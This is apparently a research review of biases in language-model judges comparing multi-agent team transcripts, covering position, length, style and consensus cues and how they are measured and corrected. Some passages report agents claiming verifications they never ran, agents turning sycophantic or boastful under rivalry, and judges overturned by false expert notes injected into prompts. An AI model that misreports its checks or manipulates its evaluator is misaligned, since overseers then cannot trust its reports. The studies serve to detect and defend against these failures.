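Whether the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict also affects the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the difference between a judge's scores in the two orders. Skipping the reasoning always reduced the average squared difference, even where it increased the average absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so skipping the reasoning prevented the most extreme reversals, possibly because a judge that has just argued for one answer assigns nearly all the probability to it. However, the evaluator then loses the explanation, which may be the only practical way to check the basis for a verdict on a long team record.

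### Why order matters, and what long records add

Two features of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, are plausible causes of position bias. The first is causal attention, which lets the model draw on earlier words but not later ones as it processes each word. The judge can therefore use the first record when processing the second, but not the reverse, and swapping the order changes which team's record is processed with the other available. The second feature is position encoding, the method by which the model keeps track of where each word stands. Some common methods tend to weaken the connection between distant words, which could favour the record nearest to the verdict.

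Neither feature can fully explain the bias, because judges that share this broad design favor opposite positions, and some show almost no preference. Padolsey's neutral labels also reduced the bias without moving the texts. Training probably matters a great deal, for instance through the order of options in the examples a model learned from. The dominant cause matters little to an evaluator who can only send prompts and read verdicts, except that it affects how far results from short texts are likely to extend to long ones.

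A judge comparing two 300-word chatbot answers decides about 300 words after the first one ends, but with two 15,000-word transcripts, the first team's conclusion may be 15,000 words back. If distance weakens that conclusion's influence, the second team has an advantage that short answers would not reveal. Shi and colleagues found only a weak effect of length, but this is little evidence about long transcripts, because they studied answers to benchmark questions and a regression is a poor guide to lengths far outside its data.

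Swapping the order may not fully remove position bias when the records differ in length, because the bias cancels only if the pull of a slot is equally strong in both orders. Suppose teams X and Y did equally good work, but X left a short record and Y a very long one. When Y comes second, X's record is far from the verdict, and the judge favours the second slot by 1.0 in log-odds. When X comes second, Y's conclusion is still close to the verdict, and the judge favours the second slot by only 0.2. The log-odds of choosing X are then −1.0 in one order and +0.2 in the other. Their average is −0.4, which corresponds to a 40% chance of choosing X even after the swap and would look like a preference for long records. These figures are invented, but in general a swap removes the part of the order effect that is the same in both orders and leaves half of the difference.

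No controlled experiment appears to have tested swap consistency with pairs of whole team discussions. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a system in which three expert agents, a moderator and a critic debate a research problem and write a proposal together. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared its proposals on 100 topics with those of three rival systems, and saw every pair in both orders. Both judges gave the debating team the highest average rating. The swap makes it unlikely that a simple preference for one position produced that result. But the judges read only the final proposals, not the debates, and the main results combine the two orders into one rating, so they do not show how often a verdict changed.

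A direct test would show the judge pairs of transcripts in which one team is known to be better, in both orders and at several lengths. In some pairs only one transcript would be long, and it would belong to the better team half the time. Repeating some prompts unchanged would measure the baseline noise. If the better team's log-odds, averaged over both orders, still depended on which transcript was longer, then swapping the order would not have removed all the bias. A further comparison would be needed to tell whether the remaining bias came from an uneven order effect or a plain preference for length.

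## Length bias and how it is separated from useful detail

A judge has a length bias if it prefers the longer of two texts when both have the same content. Real texts of different lengths rarely have the same content, so an evaluator has to decide what the extra words are worth before calling a preference for them a bias. Suppose a team traces the nightly crash to a backup job that fills the disk. Its record could be longer for at least three reasons:

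- Padding: it makes the same argument three times in different words.
- An extra fact: it adds that the crashes began on the day someone scheduled the backup.
- A corrected error: the agents first blame a memory leak, find that memory use was normal, and only then turn to the backup.

The padding gives the engineer nothing new, so any preference for it is bias. The extra fact deserves some credit, and any credit beyond that is bias. To measure this bias, an evaluator can write another version that includes the fact but is no longer than the original. If this version beats the original 70% of the time, and the long version with the same fact beats the original 80% of the time, the extra words added about 0.54 to the log-odds of winning.

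When the long record contains a corrected error, whether preferring it is bias depends on what the judge has to decide. If the judge has to decide which diagnosis is right and both records give the same one, preferring the long record is bias. If the judge has to decide which team investigated better, the long record has a real advantage because it rules out a plausible alternative, but it also contains a mistake that the short record doesn't. An evaluator who hasn't told the judge how to weigh that advantage against the mistake can't call either verdict biased.

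### What judges do with extra words

In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, two of the three judges preferred crudely padded answers in 91% of cases. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* uses a subtler test, pairing 50 answers with longer versions that elaborate on them without adding facts. It gives each judge a bias score, where 1 means always picking the longer answer and, without ties, 0.40 means picking it 70% of the time. The judges it calls Pro, Llama and Flash scored 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24, while Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version. Some of the preference for longer answers may be reasonable, since an explanation can be clearer at greater length even without new facts.

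The same paper also cut answers short, so the longer version in each pair was more complete. All four of these judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. This is weak evidence that they recognise completeness, because a judge that always chose the longer text would score 100%. Claude's result is the most informative, because it chose the longer text when the extra length was useful and tended to choose the shorter text when it wasn't.

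Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in their 21 judges. Every judge scored below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and 17 scored below 0.005. They warn against generalising, because they used one rubric and one way of measuring the difference in length. Their scale also differs from the one in *Judging the Judges*, so the scores can't be compared directly. A judge's low score on short chatbot answers may not carry over to long team transcripts.

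A more demanding test makes the better answer longer in some pairs and shorter in others. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes both kinds of pair, as well as an extreme case in which the correct answer is only "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one comes with a long chain of reasoning. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 0.30.

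*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows why it matters to test both verbose and concise correct answers. It tests reward models, which score texts for use in training, on school mathematics problems. A model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, preferred the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose but 49.5% of the time when it was concise. After a correction for length, its accuracy on the verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, which is no better than guessing, so most of its apparent skill had come from a preference for long answers.

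The four newer reward models in the same test favored concise solutions instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The correction raised the lower figure to 75.5% and barely changed the higher one. Subtracting points from long answers, on the assumption that every judge favors length, would have made this model's judgments worse.

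### Why teams make the problem worse

If three agents each write 200 words in each of three rounds, their transcript has 1,800 words. Five agents writing at the same rate over five rounds produce 5,000. If the judge prefers the larger team, an engineer can't tell whether the additional discussion improved the work or only lengthened the transcript. Swapping the order of the transcripts doesn't help, because the larger team's is longer in either position, and neither does testing on more tasks if the larger team writes more on all of them.

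In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge couldn't read the story. It saw only the arguments and quotations, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. In one version, another model criticised each draft argument and the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the criticism or the added length had helped.

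They therefore ran a tournament between six debaters, made by having GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions, and the researchers rated the debaters on the Elo scale from chess. The ratings rose notably with word count, though the paper shows them only in a chart and doesn't list the values. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge favoured longer arguments even when they were weaker.

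The tournament alone doesn't fully establish that conclusion. A debater with 300 words can include more quotations and answer more of its opponent's points, so the ratings combine the effects of padding and extra facts. But each debater argued for both answers, so an easier side of the question can't explain the result. Whatever the causes, a longer limit raised a debater's rating without any change to the underlying model, which was reason enough to control length before comparing debaters.

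In the main experiments, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and accepted 70 to 150. Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words, so they generated three candidates for each argument they needed and rejected those outside the range. If too few remained, they truncated an overlong one to fit, marked the cut and closed any quotation it had split.

They also set the same total word limit for debate and for consultancy, their alternative in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They allowed the consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, which capped both transcripts at 900 words over three rounds. The best language-model judge chose the right answer in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, and longer transcripts are an unlikely explanation for the difference. An evaluator could use the same method to compare a single agent with a team.

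In debates of up to six rounds, language-model judges were most accurate after only one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after two. Extra rounds gave the debater with the wrong answer more chances to persuade. People may use length differently. Of 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% said longer arguments made a debate easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference. These are self-reports, and finding a debate easier to judge doesn't necessarily mean judging it correctly.

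### Length in agent trajectories

When agents carry out tasks, a long trajectory is often a sign of failure. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests nine models as agents in several languages, finds that success rates generally fall as trajectories get longer, most steeply once they exceed the usual length of a successful one. Agents that get stuck keep trying after others have finished. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) finds that judges' accuracy tends to rise with trajectory length, because the long trajectories are mostly obvious failures. A judge biased against long trajectories might therefore appear accurate on such data.

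Length makes other judging tasks harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models label the individual steps of a trajectory and find the first error. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower for labeling steps and 11 to 22 points lower for finding the first error. Errors missed in long transcripts could be mistaken for a preference for length. If teams X and Y make equally serious mistakes, and the judge finds X's in a short transcript but misses Y's in a long one, it will choose Y even though it gives no credit for length itself.

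An evaluator can test a judge for length bias by adding useless steps to a good trajectory, so that the shorter version is better by construction. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test that appends repeated steps and counts how often the judge picks the longer trajectory, but its published results cover only written answers and one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. That judge preferred an answer padded with repetition in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi.

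These rates come from 40 comparisons per language, based on ten original answers, so the English and Hindi figures represent 3 and 10 errors. The padding was also slight if the paper's formula is read literally, since it adds one repeated sentence at both severity levels tested. KC combines accuracy, consistency and bias into a single reliability score, but deducts nothing for verbosity until the judge prefers the padded answer more than half the time. The padded answer is always worse, so a judge could prefer it in 50% of cases without penalty, which makes the raw rate more useful than the combined score. How often current judges prefer a padded trajectory, let alone a padded team discussion, remains an open question.

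Other benchmarks use examples chosen to break the link between length and success. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that successful trajectories of agents using office software usually had fewer steps than failed ones, so they deliberately looked for long successes and short failures. Their selection covers 104 trajectories on 52 tasks, and the judge labels each trajectory as a success or failure instead of comparing two. They did this only for the office tasks, not for the search and database tasks. One drawback is that long successes and short failures are unusual. A short failure may be an agent that gave up immediately, which is easy to spot for reasons unrelated to length.

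In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which the better and worse members have similar lengths on average. Some of the worse trajectories are natural failures. Others are high-scoring trajectories in which the researchers edited a small part of the agent's text but left the tool calls and their results unchanged. In the hardest planning tasks, the better trajectories average 6,523 tokens (words or parts of words) and the worse ones 6,554. The exception is a set of 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, where the better trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the worse ones 2,233, so a judge could do well partly by favouring the shorter trajectory.

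A panel of three language models supplied most of the labels. Two people checked 291 of the pairs, with substantial agreement between them. The best judge's average accuracy was only 70%. On tasks where the available tools were useless, judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly, which Wang and colleagues call "effort bias". The better and worse trajectories for these tasks average almost the same length (1,363 and 1,358 tokens), so a preference for length alone is unlikely to explain the bias. In team discussions, it might lead judges to reward a visible show of checking, and controlling the word count wouldn't remove the bias.

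Accuracy also fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several judges did worse than chance. The drop was largest for judges that read both trajectories together. Given the average lengths, few of the pairs can be that long, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, two transcripts of 15,000 words each would together exceed 32,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues left multi-agent records for later work.

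### Length-controlled win rates

When an evaluator already has many verdicts, regression can estimate how much length contributed to them and subtract it. The best-known version comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions and asks a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge returns a probability that the new model's answer is better. Dubois and colleagues explain these probabilities with an equation like the log-odds model:

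**log-odds of preferring the model = strength + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + difficulty**

The strength term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The difficulty term allows for instructions on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. The coefficient φ measures the influence of length. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred. The calculation has four steps:

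1. Collect the judge's probabilities and the length of every answer.
2. Use the results of all the models on the leaderboard to estimate how difficult each instruction is.
3. For each model, find the values of strength, φ and sensitivity to difficulty that best predict the judge's probabilities.
4. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability for each instruction again and average the results.

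The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It still behaves like a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%.

To make this example easier to follow, the equation uses the logarithm of the length ratio instead of tanh. Suppose team X's transcripts have 6,000 words, team Y's have 3,000, and the length coefficient is 0.4. Length then adds 0.4 × ln(2) = 0.277 to X's log-odds of winning. If the teams are equally good, X wins 57% of the time. Setting the length term to zero brings that down to 50%. If X had won 65% of its comparisons, the same correction would reduce that to 58%.

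Dubois and colleagues tested length control by asking models to be brief or detailed. When GPT-4 Turbo competed against its own ordinary answers, asking for detail raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking for brevity cut it to 22.9%. With length control, the win rates were 51.6% for detailed answers and 41.9% for brief ones. The brief answers may still have lost because they left out something useful, or because the regression didn't remove the whole effect of length. Length control also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive.

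The regression can also wrongly attribute a model's losses to length when its answers are bad. Suppose a cheating developer cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves only the best ones intact. The regression treats the short answers' losses as an effect of length and predicts that the model would do well with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced it to 12.2%.

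"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the model's win rate when its answers are longer than the baseline's and its win rate when they are shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the original win rate divided by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Change in score when models write briefly or at length | Gain from cutting bad answers short |
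|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Length balancing is easy to exploit because a few long, winning answers can count for half the score. It would also be unreliable for comparing two teams if one almost always wrote more. Length control handles both problems better, but it can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the target length of its answers.

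A comparison of two teams on a few dozen tasks provides far less information than a leaderboard. If X's transcript is exactly twice as long as Y's on every task, the equation can't separate X's strength from the effect of length. A length coefficient of 0.4 with equally strong teams fits the verdicts as well as a coefficient of 0 with X ahead by 0.277. The length ratio has to vary, and it shouldn't vary only because some tasks are harder. Hard tasks can make a team write more and fail more. The regression would then estimate a negative effect of length and raise the team's score for its long failures, much as it did for the answers that were cut short. Randomly assigning each team a word target on each task is a better source of variation.

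### Whether the correction removes real merit

The main objection to length control is that extra length may make a discussion better. Agents need words to test an idea, find a mistake and explain the correction. If the evaluator sets the length term to zero, the team loses credit for that work as well as for any padding.

The size of the problem depends on how much of the length coefficient reflects better work. In the example with a coefficient of 0.4, if 0.3 reflects better work and 0.1 is bias, a fair judge would choose X 55% of the time. The uncorrected figure is 57% and the corrected one is 50%, so the correction makes the result worse. If only 0.1 reflects better work, the fair figure is 52% and the correction helps. In general, setting the term to zero creates an error equal to the part that reflects better work, while keeping the term leaves an error equal to the bias, so full correction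 is better only when more than half of the coefficient is bias.

Xu and colleagues' proof about quality and length explains why the verdicts alone can't show how large each part is. Dubois and colleagues reply that the corrected ranking agrees better with human preferences. That is reasonable evidence for chatbot answers, although Chatbot Arena voters may have a length bias too. It is weaker evidence for team transcripts, where the additional text may record an investigation rather than give a fuller explanation.

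Some research on chatbots supports the objection. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that divides an answer's win rate into its desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information it contains, which does. According to the analysis, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The analysis led to AdapAlpaca, a test that removes the advantage of length by comparing each answer with a reference of similar length, without estimating a coefficient.

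But *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* finds that judges comparing descriptions of images favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised the share of misleading pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A team could gain the same undeserved credit by giving a long list of plausible causes, most of them false.

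Khan and colleagues found something similar in their debates, where judges were much more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they also saw the debaters' arguments. The arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. This suggests giving credit for evidence that the judge can check, such as a log entry or a test result, regardless of how many words surround it. It doesn't show that discussion is worthless, since the debaters had already read the story and the judge only had to decide whom to believe. A team investigating a crash, by contrast, may have to discuss the logs before any agent knows which entry matters.

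Length control estimates which team would win if both wrote the same amount. This is sensible for a public leaderboard, where developers would otherwise learn to make their models write more. But an engineer choosing a team for actual use wants to know which one does better at its normal length, including any benefit from longer discussion. Reporting win rates both with and without length control is safer than reporting only one. If X leads in both, length hardly matters, but if X leads only before the correction, the evaluator needs gold labels to find out whether the longer discussions produced better diagnoses.

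### Limits, cuts, summaries and matched pairs

Evaluators can also control length before the judge reads anything. Each method changes what the judge can learn about the teams.

A word limit makes the agents decide what to leave out. It works well for final reports, where both teams can reasonably describe a diagnosis in 300 words, but a limit on the discussion changes the system under test. With a total of 900 words over three rounds, a single agent has 300 words per round, while each member of a three-agent team has 100. The three-agent team may do badly because its members had too little room to explain themselves. A limit per message avoids this, but the larger team still produces a longer transcript.

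Truncation lets the teams work normally and cuts the record afterwards. It takes little effort, but the end of a discussion often contains its most important part. In the corrected-error example, a cut at the halfway point could leave the mistaken theory about the memory leak and remove the discovery of the backup job. In *BabelJudge*, KC uses truncation to make good answers worse. Khan and colleagues relied on it only when too few arguments met the length limit. If an evaluator has to truncate a transcript, keeping the final answer and cutting from the middle does less obvious harm, though it could still remove the step that justified the answer.

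A neutral summary gives the judge two records of equal length without restricting the discussion. Another model rewrites each transcript to, say, 800 words, following the same instructions for both teams. Shi and colleagues did something similar for part of AJ-Bench, where GPT-5 extracted the relevant information from long search reports and people made small corrections. The summariser might influence the verdict by omitting a weak argument, repairing a confused one or stating a guess as a fact. An evaluator can check for this by planting known errors in some transcripts and counting how many remain in the summaries. If the summaries preserve one team's errors more often than the other's, they aren't a fair basis for comparison, even at equal length.

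With matched pairs, the evaluator compares only records that are already about the same length, so no evidence is cut from either. This may leave very few pairs if one team usually writes twice as much. Those that remain may also be unrepresentative, for example if they come from tasks where the larger team agreed at once and the smaller one struggled. Alternatively, the evaluator can run the smaller team for more rounds until the lengths match. This tests whether the larger team's design is better for the same amount of discussion, but the smaller team is then no longer the one the engineer planned to use.

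Regression can't correct for length when the judge is choosing between two teams on a single problem, because estimating the effect of length takes many verdicts. A practical compromise is to have the judge compare final reports written under the same word limit and consult the full transcripts only to check specific claims. This keeps most of the difference in length out of the comparison while leaving the evidence available. The arrangement can still fail if a team leaves its best evidence out of the report. The judge might also keep reading the longer transcript and give it credit for its length, so the evaluator should test the arrangement with padded transcripts before relying on it.

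## Style, fluency and signs of agreement

Two diagnoses can contain the same facts in the same number of words but differ in style. Suppose two teams report that the backup job fills the disk, which crashes the website. Team X writes plain sentences with a spelling mistake, while Team Y uses headings, bold type and a reassuring tone. A judge has a style bias if it favors Y's report more than the presentation's benefit to the reader justifies.

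Clear writing is a merit, so some preference for Y may be fair. An engineer woken by an alarm may find the cause faster under a heading, and a garbled sentence can hide it. How much credit clarity deserves depends on who will use the text. If only the judge will read a transcript, it just has to be intelligible, and attractive formatting should count for almost nothing. Polishing also tends to add words, so a test of style has to keep length fixed or estimate the effect of length separately.

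### Formatting, grammar and facts

The 2026 *Judging the Judges* compares answers with the same content, one formatted in markdown and the other in plain prose. The revised paper adds mirrored pairs and averages over both orders, so position can't explain the preference for markdown. The bias scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

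Two people also compared 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. A slight preference for markdown may be justified, but most of the judges had a much stronger one. Because there were only 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 15 points either way. That leaves some doubt about whether the judge at 73% favored markdown more than people do, but little doubt about the judge at 97%.

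Bad grammar can cost an answer more than bad facts. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, with various factual errors, language mistakes and lengths. GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared every version with every other in both orders, and 20 human experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. These are the Elo ratings for some of the versions of about 100 words:

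| Version | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 892 | 861 | 979 |

These ratings imply that GPT-4 would prefer an answer with major factual errors to one with grammar mistakes about 63% of the time, and the experts about 22%. The experts' ratings are rough because they come from few comparisons. GPT-4 sometimes noticed major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short, correct one, so not knowing the facts doesn't fully explain its choices.

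In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed one property at a time in the answers of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%. The sarcasm was a larger change, since it affected every sentence and the error only one, and GPT-4o-mini may also have missed many of the errors.

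The same researchers asked four judges to rate answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models being judged, the overall rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style rating, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that prefers an answer for other reasons may also rate its style highly. The experiment with altered answers is better evidence of cause and effect.

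Human votes may share part of the problem. Feuer and colleagues found that, across eight leading models, Chatbot Arena's human rankings correlated at 0.81 with Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, but at only 0.65 with LiveBench, whose questions have known answers. Voters may care about abilities that LiveBench doesn't test. But an evaluator who treats their votes as gold labels could calibrate the judge to human taste in style.

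Judges may also favour text that is familiar to them. Perplexity is a common measure of familiarity, and it is low when a model finds each successive word probable. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, so they leaned towards English regardless of which answer was right. Perplexity explained only part of this. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between perplexity and preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Language had a further effect, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

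### Cues that a discussion adds

A judge reading a team's transcript also sees how the agents treat each other. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which estimates how much 87 attributes matter to judges' preferences, gives respectfulness an importance of 0.949 and confidence 0.830, compared with 0.578 for the quality of justification. These estimates don't show that judges prefer a text for its polite tone alone, because respectful texts may be better in other ways.

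Visible consensus is evidence to the extent that the agents reached it separately. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 77% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 60% of the time. Agents that share a model or read each other's messages before answering usually fall somewhere in between. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that judge debates. The judges agreed partly because they belonged to the same model family, and accuracy estimates based on their consensus didn't reliably match the official scores. Agents' answers before discussion are therefore better evidence than a unanimous vote at the end.

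A polite concession is useful when it includes a reason the judge can check, such as "Memory use was normal, so I withdraw the leak theory." If the agent just writes "Great point, I completely agree," the judge learns only that it stopped arguing.

**A confident closing summary** makes the conclusion easy to find, but it supports that conclusion only if the earlier messages do. Confident wording is different from the probability that a model assigns to its own words. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied these probabilities in debates over essay grades, in which a Constructor argues for a score and an Auditor challenges it. The study used the probabilities to identify arguments that a judge had flagged as seriously flawed. This worked fairly well for the Constructor (0.804, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but poorly for the Auditor (0.634), so a model's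 internal confidence may mean less when its job is to criticise. The judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well confidence tracks actual errors.

**A named expert role** usually comes from the prompt. Calling an agent "senior database engineer" may change what it writes about, but the title is not evidence that the agent is right. The way a team divides its work can be evidence, because a reviewer with any title improves the work if it reopens the logs and finds a mistake.

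An agent's claim that it checked something is strong evidence when the record includes the check, such as a command and its output. Without that record, a sentence like "I have verified the disk usage" is weak evidence, because a judge that reads only the agents' messages can't tell whether anyone ran the command.

### Two discussions with the same wrong answer

Suppose both teams blame the nightly crash on a memory leak, when the real cause is the backup job. Their transcripts are equally long.

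In team X, the first agent blames a memory leak because restarting the server fixes the problem. The second objects that memory use was normal until the crash, which came four minutes after the backup started, and asks to see the disk logs. The first calls this a distraction. The third sides with the first, and the team reports the leak by two votes to one, without having checked the disk.

In team Y, the first agent makes the same argument about restarting the server. The second thanks it for a thorough analysis and agrees. The third, called "senior reliability engineer", writes that it has verified the findings and that the team is fully aligned, but its record contains no check.

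A judge scoring final answers should call a tie because both diagnoses are wrong, but one scoring reasoning should prefer X. Its transcript includes an objection with a fact that counts against the leak theory and a check that would reveal the real cause, so an engineer could solve the problem by following it up. X doesn't deserve much credit, since two of its agents dismissed this good objection without answering it. The credit it does deserve is for the content of the objection rather than for arguing. If the second agent had merely said that it was unconvinced, the two teams' reasoning would be about equally poor.

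Y's unanimity is the most misleading cue here, because it makes one unchecked argument look like three agents' independent conclusions. The expert title and the claimed verification strengthen that impression. A judge could also make the opposite mistake of rewarding any disagreement as a sign of rigour.

To find out which cue a judge responds to, an evaluator could write four versions of the transcript, with and without the objection, each in a smooth and a blunt tone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the judge prefers the version with the objection 60% of the time when the tone is the same, and the smooth version 70% of the time when the content is the same. In log-odds, the objection is worth 0.41 and the smooth tone 0.85. If the effects add, a blunt transcript with the objection beats a smooth one without it only 39% of the time, so the judge would usually choose the team with the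 worse reasoning. No published experiment appears to have run this test on whole team discussions.

### Judges that can inspect the evidence

A judge with access to the server could open the disk logs instead of relying on either team's account. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges resist a misleading claim. Four judges received an agent's full trajectory and tools to inspect the results, for example by running code or querying a database. Each judged whether the agent had completed its task, and the researchers could check this independently.

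Each judge first gave three verdicts on each trajectory, and the majority was taken. The judge then gave three more after a sentence was added to the prompt, falsely saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but still failed the agent. When the opposite verdict was attributed to a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work, judges still reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

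The judges often found the right evidence but still abandoned a correct verdict. Among the correct verdicts that the note overturned, a panel of three models classed 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. Both judges also changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. This doesn't show that investigation makes a judge more suggestible, because difficult cases probably take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt.

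The note came from an outside reviewer, so the main experiment doesn't show whether inspection keeps a judge from being swayed by the agents' own account. Two other results are more relevant. When Brown and colleagues inserted the note as one of the agent's messages in the middle of the trajectory, it had about half as much effect as in the prompt. And on four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, the kind an agent's own account would usually contain. Both results suggest that judges resist an agent's claims of success better than a reviewer's criticism, but not completely. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, where false claims of success overturned more correct verdicts. The researchers suggest that the passing tests in those trajectories may have made these claims more believable.

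### Competing for the judge's favour

Agents can also change their style because they expect to be judged. In *The Hunger Game Debate* by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), agents discuss a question knowing that only one can win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". A language model rates each message for four behaviours: puffery (exaggerated, unverifiable claims about the agent's own work), inflammatory language, aggression and sycophancy. The combined score for groups of four agents appears below, along with the accuracy of their answers or the factuality of their claims, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

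| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Rivalry | Rivalry with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual searches | Competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions | Competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

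Rivalry mainly increased puffery, inflammatory language and aggression. A fair judge, which commented after every round on qualities such as correctness and clarity, reduced this behaviour. A biased judge, which praised some agents and criticised others regardless of their work, made several models much more sycophantic, and o3 and Grok-4 also became slightly more boastful.

Groups that behaved less competitively didn't always give more accurate answers. On the factual searches, the fair judge brought competitive behaviour almost back to its ordinary level, but accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments may have discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. A judge that preferred the calmer transcripts would have chosen the less accurate groups.

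The threat of removal is extreme, and these agents competed within a group, not as teams. The experiment is still a reason for evaluators to give both teams the same instructions. If only one team knows that a judge will compare the transcripts, a difference in tone may come from that knowledge rather than from how the team normally works.

### Four ways to reduce the influence of style

The evaluator could have another model rewrite both transcripts in one neutral style. This should hide differences in politeness and polish, but none of these studies tests it on team discussions. A rewrite, like a summary, can also change the content. Blunt disagreement may become mild reservation, and the objection in team X's transcript could disappear. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to put answers into a common phrasing for their perplexity measurements, and had too many to check by hand. The planted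 errors used to test summaries can also test rewrites. Rewriting can also hide which model wrote a text, which matters for self-preference.

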